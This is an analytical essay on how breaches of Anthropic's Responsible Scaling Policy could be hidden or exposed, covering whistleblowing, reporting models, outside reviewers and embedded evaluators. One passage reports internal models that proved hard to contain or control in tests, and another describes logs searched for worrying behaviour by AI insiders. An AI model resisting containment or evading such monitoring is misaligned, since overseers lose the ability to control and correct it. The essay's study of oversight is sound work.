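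Coxon did not rely on whistleblower protections, so calling him a whistleblower misleadingly suggests that they worked. He is not known to have reported anything to a regulator, and US whistleblower laws would probably not have covered posts on X. He had already quit, so Anthropic could not have fired him. If he had signed a non-disparagement clause, the company's limit on such clauses would have protected his criticism. He revealed no secret test result or document that would have put his confidentiality obligations in question.

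His testimony that he saw no compromise carries some weight because he was plainly willing to criticise, but it is limited evidence after four months in a company of thousands. He joined around the time Anthropic found the gap in its biological filters, and a researcher elsewhere in the company might not have heard about it before the public did.

Two current Anthropic employees replied to his posts in agreement. They arguably took a greater risk than he did, because they could still lose their jobs.

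### Unnamed staff and a letter to former colleagues

On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

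These accounts bear more directly on the RSP than Coxon's did. Anthropic would have broken the policy if it had determined that one of these models was significantly riskier than those it had already analysed in public, and then missed its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis. The reported fears do not show that this happened, and they are too general for an outsider to check. Six days later the company paused the general release of new frontier models. The article may have influenced that decision, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the company's new measures.

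In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. A change in culture is not itself a breach, though it can make breaches more likely.

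Former employee Shaya Zarkesh criticized Anthropic under his own name in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November (Zarkesh, 2026). He had joined the company in October 2024, risen to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026. He wrote that he was no longer confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed, and that recent events had made him feel compelled to speak.

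He argues that well-meaning people can end up weakening their own rules. If employees believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify each safety compromise that preserves its lead. He thinks this also gives them a motive to keep distrusting rivals, because the case for racing is weaker if rivals can be trusted.

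In his letter, Zarkesh gives Anthropic a good deal of credit, including for admitting external evaluators and delaying its next large training run. His main example of a safety commitment giving way to competition is the removal of the promise to pause, which he supports by linking to the analysis by Williams and Freund. Although he had worked at Anthropic for almost two years, he cited outsiders who had read the published policy. That was prudent, since public evidence raises no question of confidentiality, but it means he offers his judgment about facts readers could already have found. He does not accuse the company of violating a policy in force.

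### The routes compared

| Episode | How it became public | Delay | Did it concern noncompliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late and incomplete evaluations, October 2024 | Anthropic published its own review | At most 13 months | Yes, by Anthropic's own account |
| Dropped promise to define ASL-4 tests early | Outsiders compared versions of the policy | Visible once Anthropic published the new text | Apparently not, because Anthropic amended the policy |
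| Missing biological filters | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | 15 months from the start, four from the end | Possibly |
| Contractors' misuse of a key | An outside tip, then the same Risk Report | About four months after the tip | Unclear |
| Intrusions during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic's review, which followed OpenAI's disclosure | More than three months after the earliest | Not clearly |
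| Miscounted survey answer | METR's review, with internal access | About ten weeks | No breach alleged |
| Understated acceleration in the August report | METR's review, with internal access | 12 weeks | No breach alleged |
| Coxon's warning | Posts on X and an interview | On resigning | No |
| Fears about unreleased models | Unnamed staff in the press | Unknown | No specific breach alleged |
| Zarkesh's criticism | A public letter | About three months after he left | No |

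No shortfall in the table is known to have surfaced first through Anthropic's internal channel or a legally protected disclosure. The April tip is the closest to an exception, but it came from outside the company, and nobody has said who sent it.

These cases don't show that the channel has failed, because Anthropic has published what went wrong but often not how it first found out. An employee's report might have led to the discovery of the missing filters, or alerted the reviewers in 2024 to the weak elicitation, and the public account would look much the same. If a report led to a quiet correction, the company would have had to tell its board but not the public. Reports to the attorney general or the SEC are also normally confidential.

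The table also can't include any breach that is still secret. If Anthropic had hidden a serious breach and everyone who knew had stayed silent, the public record would look the same as if the breach had never happened. The ten episodes that did become public are a poor guide to how often serious breaches stay hidden.

The record is more informative about the problems that Anthropic's own staff were slow to notice. The filters were off for eleven months, and the first intrusion went undetected for about three months. Better whistleblower protection would not have shortened either period unless somebody had recognised the problem. In future, Anthropic could state how it first learned of each shortfall it publishes, at least where doing so would not identify an employee.

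## Whether a concealed breach would be reported: four hypothetical cases

Anthropic's biological filters stayed off for eleven months, apparently because nobody who might have complained knew. Bringing a concealed breach of the RSP to light takes four steps. Someone must see the facts, recognise them as a breach and report it, and the report must reach a person who can act on it or publish it, such as a director, a regulator, an outside reviewer or a journalist. Whistleblower laws and limits on contracts mostly make reporting safer. They do little for an employee who never saw the evidence, or who saw it and thought it was fine.

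### How much extra witnesses help

Suppose n people know the facts, and each independently has the same probability, p, of getting through the remaining steps. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of exposure is about 10% with ten witnesses and about 87% with 200. A company with a large, well-informed staff would then find it hard to keep a secret even if nearly everyone was timid. This is roughly the hope behind showing unredacted Risk Reports to hundreds of people.

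The 1% is only an illustration, and the assumption that witnesses act independently is a bigger problem, because colleagues hear the same explanations. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a respected manager has convinced everyone that nothing is wrong, so nobody reports, and a 50% chance that he hasn't, in which case each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure with 200 witnesses falls from 87% to 49%.

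Witnesses may also all report to the same officer. If there is a 50% chance that he would bury this breach, the chance of exposure cannot exceed 50%, however many people write to him. Adding a second recipient who is independent of him could raise that chance more than adding another hundred witnesses.

People also wait for each other to report a breach. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game in which everyone gains b if at least one person acts, but whoever acts loses c. An employee may want a breach exposed but prefer that a colleague take the risk of reporting it.

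Let q be the probability that each witness stays silent. Reporting gives a witness b − c for certain. Silence gives her b unless the other n − 1 people all stay silent too, so its average value is b(1 − q^(n−1)). She is willing to do either only when these values are equal, which happens when q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody reports is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Witnesses | Nobody reports: independent, p = 1% | Nobody reports: volunteer's dilemma, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody reports: volunteer's dilemma, c/b = 0.1 |
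|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 46% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 50% | 10% |

In Diekmann's game, adding witnesses makes it slightly more likely that nobody reports. When a person's loss from reporting (c) is half the value they get from exposure (b), each person's chance of reporting falls from 50% with two witnesses to about 7% with ten and about a third of 1% with 200. As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports approaches c/b, so the way to get more reports is to reduce the loss from reporting or increase the value of exposure.

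Real groups seem to do better than this. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory and reported in 2017 that individuals did volunteer less in larger groups, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. Laboratory subjects don't risk their careers, though. The game also assumes that each witness knows about the others. Someone who thinks she is the only witness has nobody to wait for, so tight secrecy inside a company may leave fewer witnesses but make each of them more likely to report the breach.

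### Evidence from other industries

Some of the best data on how often employees speak up comes from corporate fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that the company did not reveal itself, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

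Financial rewards appear to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

All of those frauds came out eventually. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate comes from comparing former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen with other companies. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The true share is probably lower than a third, since the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

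A concealed breach of the RSP could easily have less than a one-in-three chance of coming to light. Fraud is illegal, its victims sue, and auditors are supposed to look for it, all of which help expose it. On the other hand, many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about dangerous AI, which may make them more willing to report a breach than employees of an ordinary company are to report fraud.

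Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal hotline reports from over 900 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the provider that Anthropic's December 2025 policy named for anonymous reports. Companies whose staff used the hotline more later had less legal trouble. According to a 2018 summary of the work, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over three years. This may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company.

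In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, 86% of American workers who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, and 79% of those said they had suffered retaliation. But people usually report to their own manager. For a breach that management wants to hide, p is the much smaller probability that a report gets past that manager to someone who will act on it.

There seems to be no good public survey of whether staff at AI companies know about their reporting channels or trust them. AIWI writes that many employees do not know their company has a reporting system until it is too late, but gives no figures for AI companies. Anthropic already polls its researchers about how much faster AI makes them. It could just as easily ask them whether they know where to report a breach and whether they think reporting one would end their careers.

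### What changes the odds at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its guarantee of fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and kept a minimally redacted version for the rest of its regular-clearance staff. It explained that some information may be both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is a fair reason, because a company with more than 5,000 staff has to assume that a few of them will leak.

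The effect of cutting the number of readers from 5,000 to 200 depends heavily on p, each reader's chance of exposing a breach. If p were 1%, the cut would lower the chance of exposure from nearly 100% to 87%. If p were 0.1%, the cut would lower it from 99% to 18%.

Most readers, however, did not witness what the Risk Report describes. A salesperson who reads that a model was no help with a pathogen cannot tell whether this is true. A useful witness knows both what happened and what the report claims about it, and the July change could mean that different people know each. If eight people ran a test and only one of them is among the 200, the other seven may find a redaction where their result should be and assume that the redacted text contains it. They would also have to find the relevant passage, and the public version of the August report alone is 186 pages long, according to the commentary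 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic does not say in the RSP how it chooses the 200. It could avoid most of this problem by letting everyone who supplied evidence read the unredacted passage that relies on their evidence.

The company also plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how the model should behave. With good logs, an investigator could check a one-line anonymous tip without asking the sender for proof.

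The same logs would show who had opened the relevant file the day before the tip arrived. A system built to detect insider threats might well flag an employee gathering evidence for the attorney general. Anthropic's list of things to search for does not include breaches of the RSP. Adding them, and forbidding anyone to use the logs to identify a whistleblower, would make the system much more useful for exposing breaches.

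Equity discourages reporting by lowering b, what exposure of the breach is worth to an employee, rather than by raising c, her cost of being the one to speak. If news of a breach took 5% off the share price, an employee with $4 million in stock would lose $200,000 no matter who reported it. The loss lowers b for every colleague who owns shares, and if b falls below c for all of them, nobody reports. An SEC award could more than make up for the loss, but only when the breach also involved deceiving investors.

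Loyalty to the mission can make staff more or less likely to report a breach. Someone who joined Anthropic to make AI safer should put a high value on exposing a dangerous breach, but the same loyalty can supply the unselfish excuse for compromises that Zarkesh described. I suspect loyal staff are more willing than most to object inside the company and less willing to go outside it. That would help with mistakes the leadership wants to fix but do little about breaches it wants to hide.

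### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

Outsiders with inside access can serve as additional witnesses. They are less likely to stay silent for the same reasons as employees, because they have a different employer and should own no Anthropic stock.

Reviewers of a Risk Report receive it within a week of when the board and the trustees do, and Anthropic can withhold material from them only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they must consider whether any redaction in the public version matters to their disagreements with the company. They are therefore well placed to catch something that Anthropic cut from the public version, but if Anthropic also left it out of the private version, they may have no way to notice.

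Reviewers do better when they can see the underlying evidence, which is how METR found the miscounted survey answer in the February report. After its review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The annual third-party review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It should catch a missing approval or a late document, but it would not evaluate the quality of a risk assessment. Anthropic has not promised to publish the findings.

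Embedded evaluators are the newest group that could detect a concealed breach. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside teams ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it keeps its commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Later that month, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started and that SecureBio, which works on biological threats, was also an evaluator.

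Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

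That encouragement may do more to expose a concealed breach than any of the formal terms. An employee can mention a doubt over lunch to an evaluator who is free to publish, without filing a complaint and probably without breaking a confidentiality clause. This would be much easier for her than making a formal accusation, but she would have less protection if a manager took it badly. Evaluators are not among the recipients of disclosures protected by SB 53, and the RSP's promise against retaliation is part of its noncompliance process.

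Critics doubt that any of this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

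The point about authority is correct, and Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. But an evaluator can expose a breach with only the freedom to publish, without a bank supervisor's power to give orders. As for closeness, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company had told the public it had not reached. A captured reviewer would probably not have published that.

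The staffing objection is harder to answer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the autumn team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team worked for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. If ten of 5,000 employees knew about a breach, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen employees would have about a 3% chance of including one of the ten. METR chose its interviewees to learn about the pace of research, so its chance would have been far higher for a breach related to that subject, and perhaps lower for one involving biology or security.

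Accenture has more people and is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but it is building a business on access to AI companies, which gives it a reason to avoid antagonizing the first one that let it in. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

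### An adverse result left out of a Risk Report

Eight people run a trial in which volunteers with basic scientific training use a new model to plan the production of a pathogen. The model helps them far more than anyone expected. The next Risk Report describes the other biology tests but omits this trial from both its public and private versions. Anthropic has promised to document its capability evaluations and their results for every model a Risk Report covers, so deliberately omitting the trial would be a breach.

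The company knows this is a weak point. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

All eight people see the result, but they may not recognise the breach, because trials do sometimes go wrong. Someone may argue that the volunteers were unusually skilled or the grading too lenient, and if that were true, a footnote might have been enough. If each of the eight independently had a 10% chance of getting the omission to someone who would act, there would be a 57% chance that at least one would succeed. The real figure is probably lower, because they would all hear the same explanation from the same team leader.

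Employees do have one route that requires no accusation, because the board and the trustees receive the internal feedback on each Risk Report. A comment that reads "the March trial is missing" could therefore reach people outside management without anyone calling the omission noncompliance. The comment might not get through if somebody condensed the feedback first, and the directors would also have to notice it among what may be hundreds of others.

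A reviewer who received only the private Risk Report would see no evidence of the trial. An embedded evaluator with access to the test records might come across it, and SecureBio would be more likely than METR's autumn team to look in those records.

I expect this breach would reach a director more often than not. It would be much harder to get it to the public, because the result is confidential and the law protects employees who report to the attorney general but not those who go to a newspaper. The best chance of public disclosure is that the directors or an evaluator insist on a correction, which Anthropic would then have to publish.

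### A riskier internal model that nobody "determined" to be riskier

Hundreds of researchers use a new internal model every day, and many of them think it is more dangerous than any model Anthropic has publicly analysed. Nobody in authority formally "determines" this, so Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis never starts.

This case has the most witnesses, but they hardly help, because if none of them can recognise a breach, p is zero and the formula gives zero for any n. They can see a danger, but a danger is not in itself a breach of the policy, and there is no agreed test that would prove them right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is so immature that companies rarely make claims about it that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. Two honest experts could use the same model for a month and disagree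 about whether it was significantly riskier than the last one.

Anthropic is clearer about one kind of deployment. At a minimum, it counts any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" as significantly riskier. An engineer who knew that a thousand copies of the model were designing and running experiments every night could cite those words. Leadership could reply that the research is not *fully* autonomous because people still choose the goals and read the results.

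Someone who heard a manager suggest not writing the conclusion down until after the next release would be a much better witness. Their testimony would show that the company had in effect made the determination and was hiding it. Perhaps four people would have been present, all of them senior.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. If he is right, Anthropic would probably handle the model with care, but it could do so without publishing anything.

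Evaluators could bypass the wording, because they can publish their own view of a model without first showing that Anthropic has broken a rule, as METR did when it published its doubts about the August report. But METR would need to examine the model, and in the autumn it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The public would probably hear that staff were frightened, as it did in November, but not learn whether a rule had been broken. Anthropic could close most of this gap by recording a dated yes-or-no decision for every model it deploys widely inside the company. Any of those hundreds of researchers could then recognise a failure to decide, because it would be a missed deadline.

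### A complaint about the RSO that never reaches a director

An employee uses the anonymous hotline to report that the RSO approved a Risk Report knowing that one of its main claims was false. Because the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, it must go to at least one board member. But the case manager classifies it as a complaint about the evaluation team and sends it only to the RSO, who closes it.

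Anyone who saw the whole file would recognise this breach at once, but almost nobody will see the whole file. The case manager and the RSO know where the complaint went, but both would have to incriminate themselves to reveal it. The employee doesn't know who read her complaint, so she may assume that a brief reply saying the company has looked into the matter is the board's answer.

She can improve her chances by asking in the complaint for confirmation that a named director has read it. If she gets no confirmation, or if she filed under SB 53 and does not receive its monthly updates, she knows to try another recipient.

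The board might also find out, because to hide this complaint the RSO would have to omit it from the quarterly update or describe it misleadingly. The outside company that runs the hotline presumably keeps its own records, so a director could detect an omission by asking the company how many complaints came in and comparing that with the number in the updates. A misleading description would be harder to spot, because the director would have to ask for the original text.

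The annual procedural review is well suited to detecting this kind of breach. A reviewer could make the same comparison, or submit a test complaint about the RSO and see where it went. But Anthropic limits the review to the policy's "main procedural commitments" without listing them, and complaint handling may not be among them. An embedded evaluator could also ask for the file. If lawyers had carried out the investigation, though, Anthropic might be able to redact the evaluator's account of it as legally privileged.

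The misdirected complaint could easily sit unnoticed for a year. After that, a reviewer who thought to look might find it in an afternoon.

### A decision that Anthropic has no lead

Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, and its duty to delay depends on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its leaders have private information suggesting that the nearest rival is about nine months behind. They decide that the evidence is not "clear" and do not delay.

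If they sincerely believe that, they have complied, and nine months might reasonably count as "soon". Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgment. The decision is a breach only if the leaders privately thought their lead was clear and pretended otherwise to avoid a delay, and the evidence would be in their heads or in a few messages.

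Perhaps ten people would see the estimate of the rival's progress, probably including executives with some of the largest shareholdings and the strongest belief that Anthropic should stay ahead. If c is half of b, Diekmann's formula gives a 46% chance that all ten stay silent. If c is greater than b, as it may well be for people in this position, nobody would speak up.

Other employees might not know that the leaders had considered the question, and Anthropic does not promise to announce it. It promises to analyse its competitors in a Risk Report only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument. Leaders who considered the risk acceptable could leave the subject out. The trustees could ask about it at a regular briefing, but they would rely on the same ten people for an answer.

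Outsiders might discover a contradiction in Anthropic's claims about its lead. If Anthropic told investors that it was well ahead but told the trustees that rivals were close behind, at least one statement would be misleading, and an employee who had seen both could take the investor statement to the SEC. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could compare the unreleased models directly, although confidentiality would presumably stop them from telling one company about another.

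Without such a contradiction, a witness could show only that the leaders had made a convenient judgment. Anthropic could make these judgments easier to check by giving the trustees a dated written estimate of its lead, with reasons, whenever it was about to finish a highly capable model. The trustees could later compare the estimate with the date a rival's model appeared.
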